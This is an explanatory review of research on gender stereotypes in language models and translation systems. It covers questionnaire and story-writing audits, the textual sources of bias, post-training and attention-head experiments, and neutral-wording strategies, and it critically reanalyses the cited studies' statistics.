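The models described both men and women by their looks, but in different terms. The words for men are mostly about size, shape and facial hair, while several of the words for women are compliments. "Handsome" is not among the 20 words listed for men. This fits the translation results, where beauty was the most consistently feminine GEST stereotype. For non-binary people, almost all the distinctive words are about gender itself rather than the body.

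None of the distinctive words was negative, so this test can't show whom the models would describe as ugly. Cheng and colleagues argue that compliments can still do harm by reducing a group to a type. The words also differed between ethnic groups, which the list for women in general doesn't show. "Petite", "delicate" and "silky" were distinctive in descriptions of Asian women, and "curves" and "curvaceous" in descriptions of Latina women.

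Cheng and colleagues found that the models used more stereotyped words than people did when describing Black and white people, but they didn't make this comparison for gender. Novels offer a rough substitute. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict GAPA ratings and applied it to physical descriptions from 100 works of fiction published before 1923. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings it hadn't seen. The features that authors gave male characters were more strongly associated with men, and those they gave female characters with women. Male authors also gave their male characters slightly less feminine features than female authors did. The model predicts how Americans today would read these phrases, which may differ from what the authors meant.

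If a model that writes alt text chooses its words in the same way, leaving out "man" and "woman" won't hide the gender it has assumed. It might call one person's face "delicate" and mention another's jawline, even if the faces look similar.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and the German study is newer and covers eight models, but it found little about looks. Gnadt and colleagues asked the models for stories and sentence completions about people identified by a name, a family role or a job. They scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in texts about women to its frequency in texts about men. The words that differed most by gender were about football for men and about art and fashion for women, such as "brush stroke" and "boutique".

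The newer models may still call women beautiful. A request to describe oneself is more likely to elicit comments about looks than a request for a story, which elicits hobbies and events. The scoring may also matter, because a ratio is highest for words that appear almost exclusively with one gender, even if they are rare. A common word such as "beautiful" could be three times as frequent for women as for men and still rank below "boutique". The names Greta and Muhamed also affected the word lists, because they led some models to write about famous people and their interests.

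## Personality and gender in language models

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure personality traits, such as how much people worry or how easily they forgive. An LLM can fill in the same questionnaire for an imaginary man and an imaginary woman, and the difference between its answers shows which traits it associates with each gender. Unlike the adjective lists in the translation tests, these questionnaires have published results for people.

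### The HEXACO questionnaire

HEXACO is a model of personality with six broad factors, and its name comes from their initials, with an X for extraversion:

| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | Fair and modest, even when cheating would pay |
| Emotionality | Fearful of danger, anxious, sentimental, in need of support |
| Extraversion | Confident, sociable, energetic |
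| Agreeableness | Patient, forgiving, flexible |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, hard-working, careful |
| Openness to Experience | Interested in art, ideas and unusual people |

The questionnaire comes in three lengths. The middle one has 100 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sixteen statements measure each factor, and the remaining four measure altruism. A person's score for a factor is the average of the 16 ratings, after reversing the ratings for statements that describe the opposite trait.

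Researchers usually express the gap between women and men as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of scores within each group:

*d* = (*M*_women − *M*_men) / ½(*SD*_women + *SD*_men)

*M* is a group's average score, and *SD* is its standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If women average 3.4 and men 2.8, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.6, *d* is (3.4 − 2.8) / 0.6 = 1. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 76% of the time.

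Among people, Emotionality has by far the largest gender difference of the six HEXACO factors. In *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, Lee and Ashton (2016) found that women scored higher than men on it, with a *d* of 0.92 among about 100,000 people who took the test online and 1.23 among 2,868 students. Women also scored higher on Honesty-Humility, with a *d* of 0.42 online and 0.49 among the students.

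### A hired candidate known only by sex

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, gave this questionnaire to six LLMs in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The prompt put the model in the role of a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". It gave only the candidate's sex, then asked the model to rate all 100 statements, with "he" or "she" as the subject.

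Each model rated 400 male and 400 female candidates in each language. The order of the statements and the meaning of the numbers changed every time, so a 2 might mean "strongly agree" in one run and "disagree" in the next. The models had to answer every statement and had no neutral option, so they couldn't reply that sex alone reveals nothing about a person, as some models did when asked about the looks of non-binary people.

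The table shows *d* for Emotionality. The last row gives the difference in people's descriptions of themselves, from a survey of 347,192 people in 48 countries. That row uses the United States for English and Hong Kong for Chinese, because the survey didn't include mainland China.

| Emotionality (*d*) | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
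| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| *People* | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Every model rated women as more emotional than men in every language. The difference (*d*) ranged from 0.06 to 2.04 across the models, a span about 2.5 times as wide as the one between countries, which runs from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The largest difference came from Claude in Korean and was five times the figure for Koreans.

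The three American models had much higher figures than the three from Asia (DeepSeek is Chinese, HyperCLOVA X is Korean, and a Korean and a Japanese company developed Syn-Pro for Japan). Part of this gap could come from the shuffled answer scale. If a model sometimes matched numbers to the wrong answers, its ratings would be partly random, which would shrink any difference between men and women.

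Emotionality was the only factor with large differences. On the other five, no model had a *d* above 0.51 in any language.

### Facets that cancel out

Two combinations came close to the human figure in the same language, and both were in Japanese: DeepSeek with 0.52 and Syn-Pro with 0.54, against 0.47 for Japanese people. But Emotionality consists of four narrower traits, called facets, with four statements each. Syn-Pro's facets look less like those of Japanese people than its total does:

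| Facet of Emotionality (*d*) | Syn-Pro in Japanese | Japanese people |
|---|---|---|
| Fearfulness | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Anxiety | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Dependence | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Sentimentality | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Syn-Pro exaggerated the difference in sentimentality and showed none in anxiety. The total averages all 16 statements, so the excess in sentimentality made up for the shortfall in anxiety. Someone who checked only the total would conclude that the model matched Japanese people. Sampling error could explain the gaps for fearfulness and dependence, but probably not those for sentimentality and anxiety.

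Choi and colleagues also checked whether the same statements produced the gender gap in each language. For Claude, the ranking of the 16 statements was similar in English and Japanese (a correlation of 0.83) but not in English and Korean (0.26). They conclude that changing the language changes the content of a stereotype as well as its strength. The translations may be part of the reason. For instance, the English statement about being afraid to travel in bad weather is about flying in the Korean version. For HyperCLOVA X, the correlation between English and Japanese was negative, but this model showed almost no gender gap, so its ranking is mostly noise.

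### Variation between people and between runs

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they compared people's descriptions of themselves with models' descriptions of a stranger. They argue that self-reports and reports by others show similar sex differences. This was true of Lee and Ashton's students, for whom *d* was 1.23 in self-reports and 1.28 when a friend, partner or relative did the rating, but these raters had known the student for five years on average. The best comparison would be people's ratings of a stranger about whom they know only the sex, but Choi and colleagues include none. Hentschel and colleagues came closer by having people rate men or women in general, but they used a different set of traits.

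A bigger problem is the standard deviation used to calculate *d*. For people, it measures how much individuals differ from one another, but for a model it measures how much its answers vary when it rates the same imaginary candidate again. Claude's averages in Korean were 3.224 for women and 2.813 for men, a difference of 0.41 points. Its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.20, so *d* was 2.04. Lee and Ashton found that people's factor scores typically have a standard deviation of about 0.60, which would make *d* about 0.7 for the same difference.

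Averaging over 16 statements makes this contrast larger. A fearful person tends to agree with many of the statements, so averaging doesn't remove the differences between people, but it does cancel most of the random variation in a model's answers. For Claude in Korean, none of the 16 statements had a *d* above 1.03, but their average had a *d* of 2.04.

A high *d* can mean that a rater is consistent rather than that it exaggerates. If a rater knew the true averages for Korean women and Korean men, the best it could do with no other information about a stranger would be to give the average for that person's sex. Its ratings within each sex would then never vary, so the standard deviation would be zero and *d* would be infinite. A lower temperature setting would probably also raise a model's *d* by making its answers more uniform, even if the averages stayed the same.

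The difference in points on the 1-to-5 scale avoids this problem. The next table gives this difference, calculated from the published values of *d* and the standard deviations. The row for people is an estimate that assumes a standard deviation of 0.60 in every country, although the true figure may vary.

| Women minus men, in points | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
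| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| *People (estimate)* | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

By this measure, Claude's gap in Korean is about 1.7 times that of Koreans, rather than five times. Only Claude (in Korean and Japanese) and GPT-5.2 (in Japanese) clearly exceed the human figure, and every model falls below it in English. The range is about 0.50 points across models and about 0.47 across countries, so most of the extra spread across models disappears too.

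Measured in points, these models don't seem to stereotype more in Korean than in English. Claude's gap is the same in both languages, and its *d* is higher in Korean only because its answers varied less. GPT-5.2's gap is smaller in Korean. Koreans report a smaller difference than Americans do, and Claude doesn't adjust for that. This fits one of the three explanations Choi and colleagues propose, that models learn associations mainly from English text and apply them in every language.

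Choi and colleagues checked their results with two other measures, neither of which uses the variation between people. The difference in points averaged 0.33 for the American models and 0.08 for the Asian ones, so the contrast between the two groups holds up. The second measure was a version of *d* that uses the pooled standard deviation of the models' own answers. With 400 runs for each sex, it should give nearly the same results as the main formula, but the published average for the American models drops from 1.27 to 0.88 without explanation.

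### The effect of being hired

In psychological experiments, specific information about a person often reduces stereotyping. Choi and colleagues treat the decision to hire someone as this kind of information, because it suggests competence, but they conclude that it did not reduce the models' stereotyping.

Their experiment can't show this, because every prompt included the hiring decision. To measure its effect, they would have needed a second set of prompts without it. The gap might have been larger in those, which would mean the information did help. The test is also weak because getting a job is weak evidence of whether someone cries at other people's tears or likes to talk about their worries. A better test would give a fact about the trait itself, such as that the candidate stayed calm in an emergency, and check whether the gap between men and women shrinks.

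The prompt may also have encouraged the models to use the candidate's sex, because it gave them no other information. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender in a prompt can considerably change a model's choice of pronouns. An employer's system would normally have a CV or an interview as well, and the audit doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with that information.

### Traits in children's stories

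A prompt for a story can leave out a character's gender, so the story can show which gender a model assigns to a trait. Earlier work started with gender and examined related associations. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) found that LLMs given a male or female persona tended to attribute anger to men and sadness to women. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) studied reference letters written by LLMs, and its title illustrates the contrast between warm women and admirable men.

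Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 short stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt asked for one or two paragraphs that a three-year-old could understand. Some prompts added one, two or six attributes from a list of 25 traits, such as "caring" and "reckless", and three kinds of ending. The researchers labelled twelve of these 28 attributes as male stereotypes and twelve as female, based on the psychological literature.

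A program then counted gendered words and names, using a list of 14,255, and calculated a gap:

Gap = (male words − female words) / (male words + female words)

A story with 12 male and 8 female words has a gap of (12 − 8) / 20 = 0.2. When no attribute was given, four of the five models had average gaps between 0.39 and 0.47, so about 70% of the gendered words were male. But in GenderBench, most chat models made the characters of a novel mostly female, which suggests the default gender depends on the kind of story.

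Adding one attribute reduced the gap to between 0.15 and 0.28 in these four models. Masoudian and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias, but only the prompts with attributes included the phrase "about humans". Some of the change may therefore come from the stories having fewer animals called "he".

Comparing male with female attributes avoids this problem, because both kinds of prompt had the same wording. The gap was 0.30 higher with male attributes than with female ones in GPT-4o and 0.37 higher in the largest DeepSeek model, or about 15 and 18 percentage points in the share of male words. The difference was only 0.03 in the smallest DeepSeek model, which often ignored the attribute. These figures are uncertain because the published changes for male and female attributes are inconsistent with the published averages for all stories with one attribute.

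For each trait, the table gives the share of stories that were more male than the same model's average story without an attribute.

| Attribute (stereotype) | Five models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (male) | 72% | 71% |
| Reckless (male) | 69% | 95% |
| Emotionally suppressed (male) | 60% | 89% |
| Indecisive (female) | 57% | 62% |
| Leadership (male) | 54% | 47% |
| Over-emotional (female) | 49% | 53% |
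| Assertiveness (male) | 44% | 31% |
| Gossiping (female) | 36% | 30% |
| Caring (female) | 31% | 22% |
| Empathetic (female) | 30% | 13% |

Masoudian and colleagues compare such shares with 50%, but 50% isn't the neutral point. If 70% of a model's plain stories had only male words and 30% had only female words, the average gap would be 0.4, and 70% of those stories would be above that average. Comparing the traits with one another is safer.

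The stories clearly repeated the reference letters' link between women and warmth, since caring and empathetic characters were the most often female. The link between men and leadership or assertiveness was not clear. Characters in stories about these traits were less often male than those in stories about recklessness, and in GPT-4o assertive characters were more often female than indecisive ones, the opposite of the stereotype. Aggressive characters were more often male than over-emotional ones, which agrees with the earlier finding about anger and sadness.

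Flattering traits seem to make the stories more likely to be about women. In stories with two male attributes, the gap rose by about 0.25 above the baseline when both were unflattering, but fell by about 0.10 when both were flattering. The Korean results were similar, with more feminine pronouns for praise, but in the Icelandic results for words about character, flattering adjectives were more often masculine. Stereotypes still matter alongside flattery, since "gossiping" is unflattering and still produced mostly female stories.

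The word counts can't show which character has the trait. A story in which a boy bullies two girls might contain more female words than male ones, and the program would score it as a female story about aggression. Masoudian and colleagues mention this limitation. They also found that agreement with the stereotypes rose with model size, though within the DeepSeek family that trend is based on three models.

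### Assigned personalities in English and Hindi

A user can also give a model both a personality and a gender. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, had six models write as a worker in India, producing texts such as a nurse's care report or a taxi driver's record of earnings. The worker was a man, a woman or of no stated gender, and had one of 50 occupations, 25 that people associate with men and 25 with women.

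Most prompts also described a personality. The descriptions covered high and low levels of the six HEXACO factors and of the "Dark Triad": Machiavellianism (manipulating others), narcissism (self-importance) and psychopathy (acting on impulse and without concern for others). The models, which included GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, produced 23,400 texts of six to eight sentences each.

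To score a text, a program converts each sentence into an embedding. It compares this with the average embedding of sentences built from stereotypically male words and with the average for female words:

bias = similarity to male average − similarity to female average

A sentence with similarities of 0.42 and 0.39 scores +0.03, which is slightly male. A text's score is that of its most extreme sentence. Averaging all the sentences instead would give the same direction in 87% of texts.

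Kumar and colleagues found that labelling a persona male or female moved the scores toward that gender. Machiavellianism, psychopathy, Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility had larger effects than the gender label, though they publish this comparison as a chart without exact figures. The prompt also required the model to do more with personality than with gender. It gave gender one word and personality a whole sentence, and the model had to make the text fully reflect the persona's thoughts and emotions. A mechanic writing a first-person list of repairs, for example, has little reason to mention their gender.

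They also conclude that Dark Triad traits increase male-stereotyped language. Their detailed figures don't support this well. These are averages over the six models for male workers in English:

| Trait | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +0.019 | +0.022 |
| Psychopathy | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| Honesty-Humility | +0.014 | +0.015 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.022 | −0.007 |
| Emotionality | −0.008 | +0.001 |
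| Openness to Experience | −0.022 | +0.010 |

The texts for the worker low in psychopathy scored as slightly more male, even though that worker is self-controlled and considerate rather than reckless and cruel. The trait itself can't be the cause if its opposite has the same effect. The descriptions may instead have made the models write about certain subjects, such as rules and other people's behaviour.

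The two levels did produce different scores for Conscientiousness, Emotionality and Openness. High Emotionality leaned slightly female, as in the questionnaire audit. High Openness leaned most strongly female, perhaps because its description mentions art and nature, and the Hindi list of female words includes poetry, dance and literature.

The word lists make the scores hard to interpret. The English list for men includes "comfort", "compassionate" and "cute", and the one for women includes "champion", "diabetic" and "Russian". "Attractive" is on both. Kumar and colleagues say they translated the English words into Hindi and refined them with native speakers, but the published Hindi lists are quite different, with words for cricket bats and mathematics on the men's list and saris and kitchens on the women's.

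Three people also compared 100 pairs of texts about the same job and gender, one written with an assigned personality and one without. They judged the text with a personality more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones, but they had to pick one even if neither seemed stereotyped. This supports the idea that assigning a personality can bring out stereotypes, but Kumar and colleagues don't report whether the raters' choices agreed with the program's scores.

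In some of the researchers' examples, the models expressed the same trait differently for men and women, a difference the scores could easily miss. When Llama 3.3 wrote as a domestic worker with high psychopathy, the woman secretly sold her employer's cooking oil and planned to shrink the laundry, while the man openly ordered biryani at the household's expense and took a nap. When Gemma wrote as an engineer with high Emotionality, the man was full of pride in his genius and the woman worried about accidents. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore don't show how common the difference is.

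## Where the associations come from and what reduces them

Translation systems and language models learn from text that people wrote, so their stereotypes most likely come from how people write about men and women. Large collections of English text contain many of the same associations, especially the flattering ones.

### How books describe men and women

Hoyle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, studied the adjectives attached to words such as "man", "queen" and "aunt" in 3.5 million books. A program that analyses grammar had found about 37 million pairs of a noun and an adjective. For each adjective, the researchers estimated how much more often it described men or women than its overall frequency would predict. They used a sentiment dictionary to separate positive, negative and neutral uses. These are some of the most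 distinctive words:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Women | pretty, beautiful, lovely, chaste, gentle | ugly, horrible, unmarried, hysterical, sullen |
| Men | brave, responsible, ambitious, loyal, rational | unjust, violent, weak, stupid, brutal |

When the 200 most distinctive adjectives for each gender and sentiment were sorted by subject, those for women were significantly more often about the body and feelings.

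The positive adjectives in the books resemble the translation results, with beauty for women and courage for men, but the negative ones don't. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues gave "weak" and "stupid" as examples of words that tend to become feminine in Icelandic, but in the books both are among the 25 negative adjectives most distinctive of men. "Ugly" is on the list for women, although unflattering words for looks leaned masculine in Icelandic. Overall, the books didn't describe either gender more negatively. The only significant difference in sentiment was that the adjectives for men were more often neutral.

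These lists are noisy. "Financial", for example, ranks among both the positive and the negative adjectives for men. The books' associations only partly match people's stereotypes. Their correlation with human judgments was 0.59 for a list of 63 adjectives and 0.33 for a list of 300. One reason is that writers tend to mention what is unusual. In the books, only men are described as "effeminate", though people judge the word to be highly feminine.

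### How frequency can produce a masculine default

The books also mention men about twice as often as women, with 62.7 million male nouns and 30.2 million female ones. The odds that an adjective *a* describes a woman depend on this imbalance as well as on the association:

P(woman | *a*) / P(man | *a*) = [P(*a* | woman) / P(*a* | man)] × (30.2 / 62.7)

The last factor is about 0.48. Suppose writers use "gentle" 1.5 times as often per mention of a woman as per mention of a man, and "beautiful" ten times as often. The odds are then 0.72 for "gentle" and 4.8 for "beautiful", so women make up 42% of the gentle people in the text and 83% of the beautiful ones. A system that learned these proportions and always chose the more likely form would make "gentle" masculine and "beautiful" feminine, even though writers associate both words with women. It would choose the feminine only for adjectives used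 more than twice as often per mention of a woman as per mention of a man.

This could explain why many translation tests found a masculine default with a few exceptions, mostly words for beauty. Web text may add to the default in another way. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022) compared the contexts of words for people in general, such as "individual" and "humanity", with those of words for men and for women. The contexts of the general words were more similar to those of the words for men.

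### Traits in word embeddings

These comparisons use word embeddings, which place words used in similar contexts close together. The gender association of a trait word is how much closer the word is to words like "she" and "mother" than to words like "he" and "father".

In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) made embeddings from seven collections of English with more than 65 million words in total. The collections included conversations between parents and young children, adults' phone calls, books, films and television. They found gender stereotypes in every collection and across lists of more than 600 personality traits and 300 occupations.

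They also found that female words were closer than male words to "good" words, with a standardized difference of 0.53. The "good" list included "fun", "laughter" and "delight", and the "bad" list included "murder", "disease" and "killer", so the result doesn't show whether people use more flattering adjectives for women. It therefore may not contradict the idea that text links women with unflattering qualities.

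Hoyle and colleagues point out another weakness of embeddings. Embeddings record which words appear in similar contexts, so an adjective can be close to "she" without describing a woman. In "she thanked the brave soldier", "brave" is near "she" but describes the soldier. Counting the adjectives that modify each noun avoids this problem.

Gender associations with looks may have lasted longer than those with personality. Bhatia and Bhatia, in *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time* (2021), used embeddings made from American text for each decade of the 20th century. Gender associations weakened over the century, mainly for words describing personality rather than physical traits. This fits the finding that beauty is the most consistently feminine stereotype in translation. However, the study's list of physical traits contained only ten words, such as "burly" and "petite", and none was plainly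 an insult.

### What the text can't show about a translation system

An association that appears in both books and translations doesn't prove that one caused the other. The book collections are samples of English, but a conventional translation system learns mostly from sentences paired with human translations, in which the translator has chosen a gender. If most of the people who said "I'm stressed" in translated film subtitles were women, a system could learn to make "stressed" feminine, and counting English adjectives would not reveal it. Google Translate's use of the Icelandic phrase *dugleg að* for women who were good at housework may also come from the target language.

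None of these text studies trained a translation system. Researchers could test the cause directly by training two copies of a system on text that differs only in how often "strong" describes women, then comparing their translations of "I am strong".

### Grammatical gender

Another possible source is grammar. Many languages give every noun a gender, including nouns for objects. For example, the Spanish word for "bridge" is masculine and the German one is feminine. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Spanish speakers tended to describe objects like bridges with words such as "strong", while German speakers preferred words such as "elegant". Several later studies failed to replicate this.

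Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, ran a similar experiment on two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They asked the models for adjectives to describe nouns in ten languages, translated the adjectives into English to remove any gendered endings, and trained a classifier to predict each noun's gender from the translations. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With Mistral, the classifier was right for 54% of nouns in Hindi, 69% in Greek, and between those figures in the other languages.

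The classifier's average accuracy fell to 58% when it was trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth. Its accuracy on Hindi was 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing, although the paper calls this transfer reliable even for Hindi.

The classifier may have beaten chance for reasons other than grammar. "Brave" and "dedicated" were typical of masculine nouns, which suggests that the lists included words for people, such as "soldier". If so, ordinary stereotypes about people would affect the result. Nouns of one gender can also have related meanings. In Spanish, for instance, many abstract nouns end in *-dad* or *-ción* and are feminine. An effect of noun gender also can't explain the gender of "I am strong", which contains no noun.

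### Verbs, adverbs and adjectives

The type of word may also matter, since some tests use adjectives and others use verbs. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models. They compared these associations with people's ratings of how concrete (like "rock") or abstract (like "justice") each term was. The more abstract a term, the more strongly the models tended to associate it with men.

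Verbs and adverbs leaned male, scoring 0.18 and 0.22 standard deviations above the average for all words, while nouns for physical things leaned female, at 0.12 below. Adjectives were fairly abstract too, but as a group they didn't lean male, so the masculine default in translations of "I am" plus an adjective probably doesn't come from the type of word. In GEST, many of the Slavic sentences mark gender on a past-tense verb, so some of their masculine forms could reflect the male lean of verbs as well as the stereotype.

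Abstractness could also help explain why words for looks and character differ in their gender associations. Words for looks are generally more concrete, so they should lean more female. But the effect is weak. For single words, the average correlation between concreteness and male association was −0.085, so concreteness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gender association. This explanation also implies that "ugly" should lean female just as "pretty" does, but the Icelandic results suggest otherwise.

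### Prior bias and later training

A model's default gender can change after its first stage of training. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* introduced the term "prior bias" for this default, which is measured by translating sentences with "they" and calculating what share of the gendered translations is masculine.

Llama 2 had a masculine prior bias of 85.3% in Italian. Further training on translated and other text left it almost unchanged at 85.6%. Instruction training on translation tasks, which produced TowerInstruct, then lowered it to 75.2%. According to the paper, these results show that post-training reduces the masculine default.

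Manna and colleagues later tested more models and found that it doesn't always do so. The table also gives minimal pair accuracy, the share of cases in which a model got the gender right both when the sentence contained "he" and when it contained "she".

| Model | Italian: both right | Italian: prior bias | Spanish: both right | Spanish: prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13% | 86% | 16% | 86% |
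| → TowerInstruct | 33% | 76% | 44% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 | 10% | 86% | 20% | 87% |
| → GemmaX2 | 43% | 78% | 72% | 73% |
| → TowerPlus | 64% | 89% | 87% | 93% |

Post-training made every model better at using "he" and "she", but it didn't affect the default consistently. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus both started from Gemma 2, and the default weakened in one and strengthened in the other. The effect seems to depend on how the model was trained, but neither paper identifies which step is responsible.

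Better use of clues can also make a model less accurate for men. In Italian, TowerInstruct gave women the correct gender 52% of the time, compared with 23% for Llama 2, but its accuracy for men was 73%, compared with Llama 2's 81%.

### Switching off attention heads

Manna and colleagues also looked for the parts of these models that use the clue. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small components that set how much information each word takes from earlier words. The researchers ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to "he" or "she" as the model wrote the translated job title. They then switched off the top head, then the top two, and so on up to 20, and recorded the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as *il* and *la*.

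They used only sentences that the model originally translated correctly. The table shows how often the preferred article changed to the wrong gender in Italian.

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74% | 10% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 50% | 8% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27% | 1% |

Results were similar for French and Spanish. Switching off randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, so the damage came from switching off these particular heads and not from a general loss of ability.

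Manna and colleagues interpret the heads as part of a correction mechanism, in which the model defaults to the masculine unless a clue overrides it. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that the heads carry only feminine clues. Even if the heads carried "he" and "she" equally well, losing them would mostly harm feminine translations, because the model would still produce masculine ones by default.

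The default can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, TowerPlus would have switched to the masculine most often, since it has the strongest masculine default of the three, but it switched least often. It may have other ways of passing on the clue.

Both papers tested only pronouns and job titles. In "I am pretty", the only possible clue to gender is the adjective, and these experiments can't show whether the same heads would pass that clue on. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's output for "the pretty baker" and "the baker", then checking whether switching off the heads removes the difference.

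### Neutral wording

One way to avoid the wrong gender is to write a translation that suits anyone. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, measured how often 21 systems did this with adjectives in Icelandic, Czech and Spanish, using dialogues from their 2024 test. They found five methods, all of which appeared in Icelandic translations of "cautious":

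| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| An adjective with the same form for men and women | *varkár* |
| The neuter form | *varkárt* |
| A phrase in place of the adjective | *á varðbergi* ("on guard") |
| The English word | *cautious* |
| Both endings at once | *huglítil(l)* |

Even when the English text made the person's gender clear, 39% of the adjectives were neutral in Spanish and 19% in Icelandic and Czech, mostly because some adjectives have only one form. These shares are the baseline for judging whether translations become more neutral when the gender is unclear.

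When the only pronoun for the person was "I" or "you", the neutral share changed by no more than three percentage points in any system or language. Most systems used the masculine more instead. In Icelandic, for example, the IOL-Research system's masculine share rose from 46% to 65%, and its feminine share fell from 36% to 19%.

The pronoun "they" was a stronger signal, but only five of the systems responded to it, each in one language. Claude 3.5 responded the most. Its share of neutral translations in Icelandic rose from 22% to 40%, mainly because it wrote both endings. It did this only occasionally in Spanish or Czech, with forms like *o/a*. The neutral shares of the other four systems rose by seven or eight points.

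Neutral wording can also change the meaning. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a neutral Spanish translation of "muscular", it wrote that the person had muscles. It also suggested *fuerte*, which means "strong" and could refer to character as well as looks.

A neutral ending doesn't guarantee a neutral translation either. Depending on the gender stereotype in the text, some systems translated the same adjective as a word about character for men and about body or clothes for women. They translated "thick" as "dumb" for men and "fat" for women, and "modest" as "humble" for men and "covered" for women.

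### Showing both forms

A product can show both a masculine and a feminine translation and let the user choose. If it does this for every adjective, it treats "strong" and "pretty" the same way, whichever gender the system associates with each.

Products offer alternative gender forms inconsistently. In tests by Dawkins and colleagues (2025), Google Translate tended to show both masculine and feminine forms in Spanish but only the masculine in Icelandic, and it never offered a neutral version of a gendered adjective. Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT gave masculine translations in response to a simple request. They listed both forms when told to consider gender, and neutral ones only after a reminder that gender isn't binary. In *GENDEROUS*, GPT-4o also produced balanced lists, but only because the researchers asked for every alternative.

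More recently, Manna and colleagues asked ChatGPT in July 2026 to translate two English sentences into Italian, one calling a housekeeper "he" and the other "she". Both translations used the feminine *la governante*. The researchers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. It also illustrates a limit of swapping endings, because *il governante* usually means a ruler, and a male housekeeper needs a different noun.

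Offering two versions also helps only if someone can choose between them. A company that automatically translates thousands of product reviews needs one version of each, so the system still has to pick a gender.

### Why equal totals can leave stereotypes in place

A developer might try to fix the default by making masculine and feminine translations equally common. This can make the stereotyping more visible. Suppose a system gives the masculine these probabilities:

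| Adjective | Probability of masculine | Cut-off at 50% | Cut-off at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | Masculine | Masculine |
| Clever | 80% | Masculine | Masculine |
| Gentle | 70% | Masculine | Feminine |
| Pretty | 60% | Masculine | Feminine |

With the usual cut-off, all four adjectives are translated as masculine and the stereotype rate is 0. If the developer raises the cut-off to 75%, the two stereotypically female adjectives become feminine. There are then equal numbers of masculine and feminine translations, but the stereotype rate rises to 1, the highest possible, even though the system's associations haven't changed.

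Under the GEST scoring formula, the stereotype rate can reach 1 only when half the translations are masculine, so equal masculine and feminine totals allow the most stereotyping.

GPT-4's Icelandic translations had nearly equal totals. In the dialogues by Dawkins and colleagues that vary only the manner of speaking, 36% of the adjectives were masculine and 43% feminine when the results for "male" and "female" adverbs are combined. Without the neutral forms, 59% were masculine after a "male" adverb and 31% after a "female" one, a difference of 28 points that can't be seen in the combined totals.

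The neutral share stayed at 21% to 22% with every adverb tested. Dawkins and colleagues infer that the systems choose the adjective first and its gender second. If so, a stereotype can change the adjective's ending without making a system any more likely to produce a neutral word.

### Changing the training

Retraining could reduce the association itself. One method is to add a gender-swapped copy of each training sentence. If the text contains "he is strong", the developer adds "she is strong", so the adjective becomes equally common for both. In principle this weakens both the masculine default and the stereotypes, because it balances the genders for each word as well as overall. The developer also has to change the translation to match, which is harder in a language such as Icelandic, where several words may need new endings. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* describes this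 and other established methods as only partly successful and difficult to apply to modern systems.

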